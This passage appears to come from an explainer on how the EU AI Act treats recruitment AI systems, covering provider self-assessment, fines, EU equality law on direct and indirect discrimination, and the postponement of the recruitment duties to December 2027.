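The Act sets no limit on the gap between men's and women's selection rates, and providers of recruitment systems generally assess their own compliance. A provider could record a questionable label, defend it and still sell the system. Fines for breaking these duties reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Separate EU equality law already bans direct discrimination (the counterpart to disparate treatment) and indirect discrimination (the counterpart to disparate impact), whatever method an employer uses.

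The duties for recruitment systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027.
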